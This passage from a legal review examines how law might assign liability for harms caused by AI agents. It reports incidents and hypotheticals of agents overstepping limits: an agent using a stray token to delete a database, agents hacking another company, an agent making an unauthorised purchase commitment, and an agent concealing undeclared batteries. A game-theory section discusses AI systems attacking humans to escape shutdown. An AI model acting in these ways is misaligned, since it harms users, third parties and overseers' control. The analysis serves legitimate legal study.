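Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, accept that AI agents are software and ask what the people who build them can learn from agency law, which they treat as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". In their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they observed that law and computer science both recognise the problem of instructions that leave too much unsaid. In the later article, they argue that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of the dangers, in ways "arguably stronger than" the discipline the law imposes on human agents. This offers a way around Kolt's problem that fines do not deter programs, because a program can be kept out of a system even if it has no desires.

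Much of their case rests on client-server architecture, the arrangement behind most online commerce. A client is a program that asks for something, and a server is a program, usually on another company's computer, that decides whether to provide it. The server accepts only certain kinds of request, which its owner defines in an application programming interface, or API. One of Desai and Riedl's examples is an AI agent that a user asks to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. A typical hotel booking would go roughly as follows:

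1. The AI agent sends the hotel's server a request in the required format, with the dates, the type of room and a payment credential.
2. The server checks that the credential is genuine and permits this kind of operation. A credential for reading prices, for instance, will not book a room.
3. The server compares the request with its own records of vacancies and prices, and asks the bank's server to approve the payment.
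4. The bank's server checks the user's spending limit. If the limit is 3,000 and the AI agent has chosen a villa for 9,000, the bank refuses and the hotel makes no booking.

A human travel agent with apparent authority could have bound the client to pay for the villa, leaving the client to sue the agent afterwards. The bank's limit prevents the loss, and it still works if the AI agent has changed since the user set it up. An AI agent that edits its own code might delete an approval step on the user's computer, but it would have to break into the bank's computer to delete one there.

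However, a server checks only what its owner has set it up to check. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. There was no reason for a grocer's server to refuse the order. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a more damaging failure at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task, and erased the main database and the backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token permitted the deletion and the provider's system did not ask for confirmation.

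Besides relying on APIs, Desai and Riedl would train AI agents to follow human values and have them explain their plans in advance so that users can stop mistakes. They find that loyalty and conflicts of interest, which are central to agency law, are missing from computer science, and they want developers to include them in that training. But nobody can yet verify that training has made a system loyal. Engineers can enforce a spending limit much more reliably than they can stop an AI agent from favouring hotels that pay its developer a commission.

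### The regulator's version

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also supports the instrument view. The FTC is a consumer protection agency and is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over recent incidents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He regards talk of "rogue" AI as a way for companies to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. He also said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

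PocketOS does not fit that description, because its agent broke the written rules. Ferguson's conclusion may still hold, since people created the token, left it where the agent could find it and connected the agent to the system. But the argument then depends on the access people gave the machine rather than on what they told it to do. That is a better basis for the instrument view, because it does not require the machine to have been following instructions in every accident.

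Ferguson made the remarks at a conference, and Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. The remarks also do not imply that developers are always liable. Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025.

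### When no human has been careless

If the law treats the machine as a tool, an injured person knows whom to sue but may still lose. A negligence claim requires that a human failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. Yao (2026) writes in *Acting with AI* that when an AI agent causes harm, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao would keep the ordinary rules on defects and warnings for cases of "pure tool use", but separates these from "autonomous drift" and from cases where user and machine plan together. If Yao is right, the instrument view fits only some accidents.

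American judges sometimes explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a firm could have a person approve its AI agent's riskier actions for 2,000 a year, and an accident would cost outsiders 500,000. If a reasonable firm would put the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is 500, so the firm may skip the approvals and the victim cannot recover the loss. If the chance is one in 50, the expected harm is 10,000, so skipping them is careless and the victim can recover.

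Defenders of the instrument view can reply that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. By the same reasoning, it would be enough for PocketOS's cloud provider to foresee that software with the power to delete a database might do so by mistake, even if the provider could not predict how an AI agent might find a token.

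Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, argues that only the first company whose AI agent breaks into another's systems can say it did not know this could happen. Kajunju was discussing companies' knowledge under hacking law, but the point also applies to negligence. A firm that could reasonably have assumed a one in 1,000 chance of such an incident before those of 2026 may now have to assume one in 50.

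Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section puts much of DeMott's position into statute. But it expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability, so a careful company can still win.

These replies deal with foreseeability better than with the need for a human failure. For example, a company that runs 10,000 AI agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, could foresee about ten accidents, costing outsiders 5 million in total. Approvals for every agent would cost 20 million, so the formula would not require them. The company would not be careless, yet it would know that its business will injure people and that it will not have to pay them. A defender might answer that negligence law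 has always left some victims uncompensated, such as someone hit by a careful driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel. But the company, unlike that driver, profits from an activity that it knows will cause a predictable number of accidents each year.

Crimes that require intent are harder still for the instrument view. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson reports that nobody at the company told the agents to hack anyone, and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the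 Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present statute. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, another law professor, that current law might hold nobody liable when an AI agent does what would be a crime if a person did it.

*The Phantom Agent*, an article on AI and legal intent, offers a possible answer. It argues that courts routinely infer intent or attribute it to serve the law's purposes, and have never treated it simply as a report on someone's state of mind. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent, usually by attributing an employee's intent to the company. But here no employee had any intent to attribute. A court would have to take it from the software, which DeMott's view does not allow, or from managers who knew the risk and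 went ahead, which would stretch the statute. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a more direct solution that keeps the focus on human conduct. Their bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

McCullagh, who firmly supports the instrument view, concedes a gap when a criminal takes control of someone else's AI agent and uses it to cause a loss. The criminal often cannot be found, and the developer and deployer are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Victims of unexplained accidents can sometimes rely on *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. But this may fail if the defendant did not have exclusive control of the system, and a successful hack suggests that someone else had control. For victims of these hacks,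 McCullagh would consider compulsory insurance or liability without fault.

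## Third view: make people liable as employers are for employees

Several scholars want to stop companies from reducing their liability for accidents by replacing employees with software. They would give the software no rights but judge its conduct by the standard for a person doing the same job. If the conduct falls short, a person or company pays, as an employer does under vicarious liability. *The Phantom Agent* similarly concludes that attributing a machine's conduct to people can achieve the practical effects of legal personality without granting it. These scholars disagree mainly about whose machine it is, and so who pays.

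### A human standard for software

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024) starts from the many rules that make liability depend on a state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for the politician has no such state of mind, so its owner might escape liability.

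Courts already have two ways to find liability without proof of an actual intention. They can ascribe an intention, as they do when a person acts knowing that harm is practically certain. Or they can apply an objective standard, under which a driver who tried to be careful is still liable if a reasonable driver would have braked. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only if they acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use a program would be liable if they failed to act reasonably.

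This approach treats companies that use machines more strictly than people who act for themselves. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by pointing out that courts require proof of a guilty mind largely to protect liberty, since people who fear lawsuits say less, and programs have no liberty to protect. But developers who fear lawsuits may make chatbots refuse to discuss politicians at all, and readers would lose accurate information along with false accusations. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not excuse a malicious human speaker because an audience wants to listen. That is a good reason not to give AI speech extra protection, but it does not explain why AI speech should get less protection than human speech.

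Ayres and Balkin describe three ways in which a person can become responsible: by using the program, by training or supervising it badly, or by hosting it for others when harm is foreseeable. They argue that nobody should owe less care because a program has replaced a human, so a firm that gives financial advice through software would owe its clients the same loyalty as a human adviser. For defamation, however, they compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careful journalist, because it does not check sources as a journalist would. They would examine whether its designers used filters, tested it and warned users, so a careful designer could avoid liability.

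### Control and benefit

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would hold even careful people liable and considers two ways to identify the principal. Israel's agency statute focuses on the mission and who sent the agent on it. The American definition focuses on control. Lior prefers the American definition because an AI system usually serves continuously, not on a single errand. On this approach, the principal is whoever can best monitor, supervise and guide the machine, who may be its owner, operator, designer, trainer or programmer.

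For example, a security robot patrolling a shopping centre's car park runs over a small child. The centre chose the route and can monitor the robot remotely, so Lior would probably name the centre as the principal. If the designer already knew of the fault and had not updated the software, the designer would be a principal too. Lior would not have a statute specify the principal in advance, and expects the role to shift from developers towards owners and operators as the machines become common.

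Lior also drops the rule that frees employers from liability for an employee's private conduct, since an AI system, unlike a human servant, has no life outside work. Its typical fault is "excessive loyalty", which means taking extreme measures to complete its task. On this view, Vladeck's HAL never went on a frolic, and its principal would be liable. If a hacker takes over a machine, Lior would treat the hacker as the principal but would let the victim recover from the designer, programmer or manufacturer, because hackers are hard to find. This gives the victims in McCullagh's difficult case somebody to sue, but it stretches the word "principal" to cover people who had lost control of the machine.

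Strict liability can also change how much a firm uses AI. In the earlier example, a company's 10,000 AI agents cause accidents that cost outsiders 5 million a year, and the company could prevent them only by spending 20 million on approvals. It would pay nothing under negligence law but the full 5 million under Lior's rule. It still would not buy the approvals, but it would stop using the agents if they earned it less than 5 million.

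*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) proposes a narrower test for corporations. A corporation "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The corporation is then liable for the algorithm's civil and criminal wrongs as it would be for a human employee's. *Algorithms Acting Badly*, an earlier article by Diamantis, justifies this liability on the grounds that corporations control both their employees and their algorithms, benefit from the work of both and are best placed to correct both. Under this test, prosecutors could use the existing rules on corporate crime in cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, although a court would still have to decide what counts as an algorithm's intent.

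Brady objects in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that employees can depart from a company's plans, while an AI system's conduct is inseparable from the design the company gave it. That may be true of a system the company built for itself, but not of a rented one that has since changed through use. Diamantis has also become more critical of the available options. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for a good rule, including fair outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most existing models of vicarious liability fail them.

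In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) proposes the simplest test, under which whoever deploys the machine is liable for the wrongful harm it causes in the course of deployment.

### One machine, a mixed team or a swarm

Huberman's rule works if a court can tell which machine did wrong. Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* that courts often cannot, and propose three rules for three kinds of case.

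Their example of a single machine is K1, a supercomputer that searched online sources to gauge investors' mood and predict American stock futures. It did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018 it lost a Hong Kong tycoon over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an automatic instruction to sell when the price falls to a set level. He sued the broker for $23 million.

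Beckers and Teubner would apply principal-agent liability here. The claimant must show that the user delegated a task requiring the machine to make its own decisions, that the machine breached a duty in contract or tort, and that the breach caused the loss. The rule covers mistakes that no programmer could have foreseen or explained. The user alone is liable, for purely financial losses as well as injuries and property damage. Courts would have to recognise the algorithm as capable of performing and breaching its user's duties. Beckers and Teubner call this partial legal capacity. They would grant it only in cases of this kind, and it would not make the algorithm able to own anything or responsible for paying anyone.

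Beckers and Teubner illustrate liability for mixed teams of people and machines by adapting the story of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Journalists used software to sort and select the documents. Suppose the software worked as programmed and the journalists checked its results carefully, but the newspaper still accused an innocent person. If nobody can attribute the mistake to either the software or a journalist, Beckers and Teubner would attribute it to the whole team, under a rule they call enterprise liability. The software's producer would usually pay first, then recover money from the other participants according to how much each controlled and benefited from the work. If the damages were 100,000 and the newspaper's share was 60 percent, the producer would recover 60,000 from the newspaper. The example overstates the gap in existing liability law, at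 least in England, where a newspaper can be liable for a false accusation without proof that anyone was careless.

The third case is the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed. Investigators blamed a trader whose false orders had misled other traders' programs. Beckers and Teubner attribute most of the damage to the programs, which could each have worked correctly alone but were so similar that they reinforced one another's reactions. Beckers and Teubner would compensate victims of such events from a fund modelled on the American Superfund for environmental damage. Firms that make and use trading algorithms would finance it through a fee. If the fund needed 30 million, a firm with a fifth of the market would contribute 6 million. The fund would pay only for crashes that involved a breach of law, so investors could not claim for ordinary falls in price. The regulator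 in charge could also order firms to slow their systems down.

Funds compensate people whom no other rule helps, but they are a poor deterrent because a careful firm pays the same fee as a reckless competitor of equal size. Beckers and Teubner would also let the regulator require repairs from the firms most capable of making them, which could leave the most competent firm with the largest bill.

### Who set the goal and who chose the means

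Yao also sorts cases into three groups, but by how the user and the machine divided the planning. In pure tool use, which Yao leaves to existing law, a person controls each step. In collaborative planning, one side sets the direction and the other works out or carries out the details. In autonomous drift, the machine replaces the user's goal with one the user never approved.

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent promised a Swiss businessman that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao classifies the case as collaborative planning. Because Heyneman chose the goal but not the means, Yao compares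 him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is normally not liable for how the contractor does the job. The developer or deployer would be liable if the system let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

Sometimes the machine gives advice and a person acts on it, as when a lawyer files a brief that relies on a chatbot's research. Yao compares this to a professional who consults a specialist. If the chatbot presented invented cases as genuine without any warning, its developer may be liable for misrepresentation. If the chatbot clearly warned the lawyer to check the cases, the lawyer is mainly to blame.

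Yao applies the frolic rule, which Lior rejects, to autonomous drift. If a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm without its user ever asking for this, the user is not responsible for the change, and the developer is liable for a defective design. Lior and Yao therefore both reject the conclusion that HAL's victims have nobody to sue. Lior thinks the machine never leaves its principal's service, while Yao thinks that when it does, responsibility passes to whoever built it.

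A court would use the log to classify the step that caused the harm, not the whole incident. It would look for a goal set by a human, a chain of recorded steps from that goal to the harm, permission for the harmful step, and confirmation if the step was risky. The contractor comparison is imperfect because the software, unlike a real contractor, is not liable to the victim. Yao therefore has to put the developer in the contractor's place, even though the developer may never have heard of the job.

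### One accident under three rules

Suppose a chain of electric bicycle shops rents an AI agent to buy supplies and transport, and tells it to cut shipping costs by 10 percent. The transport company requires customers to declare lithium batteries and charges 40 extra for each parcel containing them. The agent discovers that parcels described as "bicycle parts" cost less, saves this in its memory, and stops declaring the batteries. One of them catches fire in a van and burns a self-employed driver, whose losses come to 200,000. The transport company can sue the chain for breaking its terms, but the driver has no contract with the chain.

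In negligence, the driver has to prove that somebody was careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) says a principal can be careless with an AI agent by choosing it without proper checks or by failing to supervise it. The driver should win if the shops had ignored two complaints about undeclared batteries, but would probably lose if they had chosen a well-tested product and inspected a sensible sample of its bookings each week.

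Under vicarious liability, the shops' own care does not matter. If a human clerk had wrongfully described batteries as bicycle parts to save the employer money, the employer would be liable. The third view applies the same rule to the AI agent. Under strict liability, the driver would not have to show that the agent did anything wrong. If the agent had declared the battery correctly and the battery had burned anyway, an operator who was strictly liable for all harm the agent caused would still have to pay. Vicarious liability would give the driver nothing in that case, because a clerk who did the same would have done nothing wrong.

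| What happened | Negligence | Vicarious liability | Strict liability of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration, and the shops had ignored complaints | Shops pay | Shops pay | Shops pay |
| False declaration, and the shops had been careful | Driver bears the loss | Shops pay | Shops pay |
| Correct declaration, and the battery burned anyway | Driver bears the loss | Driver bears the loss | Shops pay |

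Beckers and Teubner reject strict liability for financial losses because it would make users pay even for lawful decisions, as in the last row. The case in the second row is the main reason to prefer vicarious liability to negligence. To reach that result, courts would need to extend the existing rule from employees to software.

The table assumes that the shops are the right people to sue, but scholars disagree about that. Beckers and Teubner would make the shops pay alone, because they delegated the task. Lior would probably agree, but would add the developer if it knew of the fault. Diamantis would first ask whether the shops have substantial control over a rented system. Yao would probably treat the false declaration as a means the AI agent chose, and have the driver sue the developer for failing to require confirmation. The driver could also sue the developer for a defective product,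 but Gabison and Xian note that courts often judge a design by comparing it with possible alternatives, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

The human standard is easy to apply here because clerks have always filled in such forms. It is harder to apply to work that no human does, such as changing 20,000 prices a day. A court would have to decide whether to compare the AI agent with a clerk who makes each change separately or with a manager who sets the pricing policy.

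### Users with little control

An employer can retrain, reassign or dismiss a careless clerk. The bicycle shops can give the model instructions or cancel their subscription, but they can't retrain it. Gabison and Xian point out that users may be unable to recognise a defect in an AI agent, or to change how it works if they do. This supports suing the provider, if liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. But providers reply that they can't predict how customers will use their systems, so they would face risks they can't measure.

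Beckers and Teubner answer that delegation itself creates a risk, which the user accepts in return for the benefits. The provider remains liable for the separate risks of programming, manufacturing and monitoring the product. This argument is convincing for a company, which can choose another supplier, limit the agent's permissions or keep batteries away from it. It is much less convincing for someone like Heyneman, who gave a consumer product a harmless task and went to bed. Lior's test can distinguish between the company and the consumer because it depends on who actually has control. However, neither can know before an accident whether a court will name them as the principal, so it is harder for them to decide how much insurance to buy.

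### Principals in the background

An AI agent's user does not see everyone who directs it. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper under review for a 2026 machine learning conference, one company may train the model, another host it and a third add instructions and tools before the user types anything. The developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security. The paper describes the providers as "obscured in the shadow", and they could be called shadow principals. It adds that they often use their terms of service to limit their liability or require arbitration.

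A human agent can serve several principals if they all consent, but a machine's user may not know that it has other principals. If the developer had advertised savings and so told the purchasing agent to favour cheap delivery, the shops might never learn of that instruction. A rule that only the user pays would then protect the company whose instruction contributed to the accident.

Lior would make all the principals jointly and severally liable. The driver could collect the full 200,000 from any one of them, who could then seek contributions from the rest. The terms of service would not bind the driver, who never accepted them, but they might stop the shops from recovering the developer's share. Beckers and Teubner's enterprise liability would avoid part of this problem by starting with the producer, but it applies only if nobody can attribute the decision to a particular person or machine.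 A driver who can prove that the agent made the false declaration would have to sue the shops instead.

Joint liability also requires somebody the driver can find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that an AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in the responsible position. Companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always had human officeholders a court could question or replace. If someone sets up an AI agent anonymously and abandons it, vicarious liability gives the victim a claim against someone nobody can identify.

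### Payers without money

Even a known principal may be unable to pay. If the bicycle company has only 50,000 in assets, the driver will recover at most a quarter of the 200,000. The company also has less reason to prevent accidents, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Yao concedes that deciding who should be liable does not compensate the victim in such cases, and suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

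Insurers had begun to sell cover for these risks by 2026. Yao cites a liability policy that HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, introduced in March of that year for small businesses that use AI. Existing policies may also cover some claims against AI companies. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A small company could therefore be liable for its AI agent's conduct without being covered by its ordinary policy.

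Whether the law calls a company's liability vicarious or primary may also affect whether the company can insure against it. Lior, citing a textbook on agency, says that a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts that the law attributes to the principal. Software can't be liable, so its principal's liability is technically primary. A statute that makes companies liable for their AI agents' acts would do well to state that they can insure against that liability.

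Insurance can weaken deterrence if it makes the insured company less careful about accidents. Insurers limit this by making customers pay part of each claim and by charging careless ones more. Yao proposes lower premiums for systems that ask for confirmation before risky steps, check that they are still pursuing the user's goal and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. If an accident costing 200,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year, the insurer needs 200 a year to cover it, before its own expenses. If confirmation halves the chance, the insurer needs only 100. But insurers estimate these chances from past conduct, and the bicycle shops' AI agent became more dangerous after the shops had rented it. Their insurer would need to know about such changes during the year to charge the right price.

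## Fourth view: give machines legal duties or companies of their own

Liability and insurance affect an AI agent only through the people who build, own or use it. If the bicycle shops' purchasing agent starts hiding batteries, those people can correct it only if they notice. Three proposals would therefore apply the law to the machine itself, by giving it legal duties, giving it rights so that it has something to lose, or putting it in charge of a company that a human owns.

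### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. Their proposal concerns future systems that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert. Developers would have to design these systems to refuse illegal acts, even when the principal orders them. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would not serve its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit to avoid being caught.

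Suppose the law requires the bicycle shops to declare lithium batteries, and each declaration costs 40. An inspector opens one parcel in a hundred and fines the sender 1,000 for an undeclared battery. The expected fine is 10, which is less than the cost of declaring, so a henchman leaves the battery undeclared, while a law-following agent would declare it even if nobody checked.

Higher fines would change the henchman's calculation of whether breaking the law is worthwhile, but they wouldn't make it value obeying the law for its own sake. The henchman might also hide the offence from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability for principals, but they want a further safeguard where the stakes are high, above all in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. They don't expect the market to provide it, because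 some customers will prefer an agent that breaks the law for them, which gives developers less reason to build one that refuses.

Legal scholars used to assume that programmers would have to write each law into the software. Lemley and Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), pointed out that somebody would have to translate a court's order into code before a robot could follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability, and they expect future systems to consult lawyers in hard cases. They care most about obedience to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, but they do not insist on perfect obedience to every law and might let an agent take some legal risks. A shop could hardly operate if its agent refused every contract term that a court might conceivably strike down.

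Because software has no legal personality, the proposal needs a new category. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "legal actor" as an entity that has legal duties and whose acts the law treats as its own, whether or not it has rights. DeMott would object that software is only an instrument. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that we should blame the stabber and not the knife, but that if a knife could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to.

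An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay damages, so any sanction would still fall on the people responsible for making it obey the law. The machine's own duty is useful mainly as a standard for deciding whether those people are liable. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and software that owes no duties cannot commit one. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard serves much the same purpose without calling the machine an actor.

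Many duties depend on what the offender knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts infer this from outward evidence, as they do with people. A court might treat an AI agent as knowing whatever information it received for the task. It might infer the agent's intention from its instructions, its training and the reasoning it wrote out, though written reasoning is not always reliable evidence. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where no employee intended a crime, the court could then attribute the agent's intention to the company.

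Slavery is the troubling precedent for duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention it only to reject it as a model. They concede that there may be strong pressure to grant AI agents rights too once they matter to the economy. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the main ideas without claiming a consensus.

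### Rights as something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal duties would not deter a machine that has no rights. They write about artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They assume that such a system can plan strategically, is roughly as powerful as people, and has some goals that its owner does not share. The owner will want to delete or retrain it, and the law allows this. A threat of punishment then adds nothing, because the system already expects the worst. Similarly, in Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars has no reason not to take more.

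Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by permanently taking away people's power to stop it. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then people's. The exact figures are arbitrary, and the result depends on how they compare.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
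|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whether or not people attack. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if they do, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

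One remedy would be to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding owners to delete them. Owners could still exploit a system by making it work almost entirely for them. With such protections, Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs:

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

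An exploited AI now prefers obeying to attacking, because 1,500 is more than 1,000. People prefer exploiting an obedient AI to leaving it alone, because 3,500 is more than 3,000. But this peace is fragile, because the AI would gain by attacking if people became kinder and left it alone. There must also be more than 4,000 to divide, since the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. If a one-sided attack brings only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection satisfies both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt the promise of protection, since every protection leaves people with less and they could later repeal it.

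Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose goods are worth 1 to their seller and 6 to a buyer, and the two agree on a price of 3. The next table lists the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second.

| What they do | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer does not pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller does not deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
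| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a contract, each party to a trade does better by cheating, so no trade takes place. A contract lets the cheated party sue, so both do better by keeping their promises. An AI system cannot trade this way today, because no court would enforce its contracts and its owner could take whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful damage, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals.

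A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. Small trades, however, can be repeated. Each one earns a side only 3, while a surprise attack brings 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and the choice looks like this:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
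| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade overcomes the prisoner's dilemma, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. Both peace and war are stable once the sides can trade. Neither side gains by attacking a partner who keeps trading, but a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Each side therefore has to trust the other. If peaceful trade would eventually earn a side 6,000, it should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade would earn 5,001, it needs to be about 99.9 percent sure.

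In the model, a gain in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the attack. The discount per trade would be tiny if machines traded thousands of times a day, and the trades might also grow more valuable, but the model does not establish either.

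Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has reduced conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group had something to offer the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could find work even if AI systems were better at everything, because the systems would do best to concentrate on their most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. They exclude systems powerful enough to reliably defeat humanity, because such systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking.

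### A company run by machines

Giving rights to an AI system requires some way to tell where one system ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user whose AI assistant offers to speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection to the contractor's network.

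Arbel and colleagues divide the difficulty into two problems. "Thin" identity means linking each act of an AI system to a responsible human. This is not enough, because even a careful user cannot foresee or check everything an AI agent does, so punishing people does not always prevent the harm. "Thick" identity means sorting the programs into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that misbehaved. In their example, if courts always punish Anna for what her twin Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

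The proposed solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. A human owns it and must disclose the fact, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In the internet example, it would work as follows:

1. The owner gives the assistant a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from the A-corp.
2. The assistant issues limited permissions to its helpers. One copy may look at the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100.
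3. Banks and suppliers check each permission against a public register before they accept an instruction.
4. If something goes wrong, a court treats every act that carried a valid permission as the A-corp's own, and any damages come out of its assets.

The law would not treat a helper as separate from the A-corp, so the A-corp could not plead that the helper had exceeded its authority. The managing AI therefore has a reason to choose helpers carefully. It needs money and computing power whatever its goal is, and a bad helper could waste both. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share full control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. Each survivor should then behave like a single agent, without any court having to decide what counts as one AI system.

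This works well for machines that copy or change themselves. If the managing system copies itself, adjusts its weights or hands over to a successor, the company still owes its debts, just as an ordinary company does when it replaces its staff. A copy that escaped to another computer would have no key and no assets, so it would struggle to buy the computing power to run. Arbel and colleagues admit that some sellers would supply it without asking questions, which is one reason they eventually want A-corps to be compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public.

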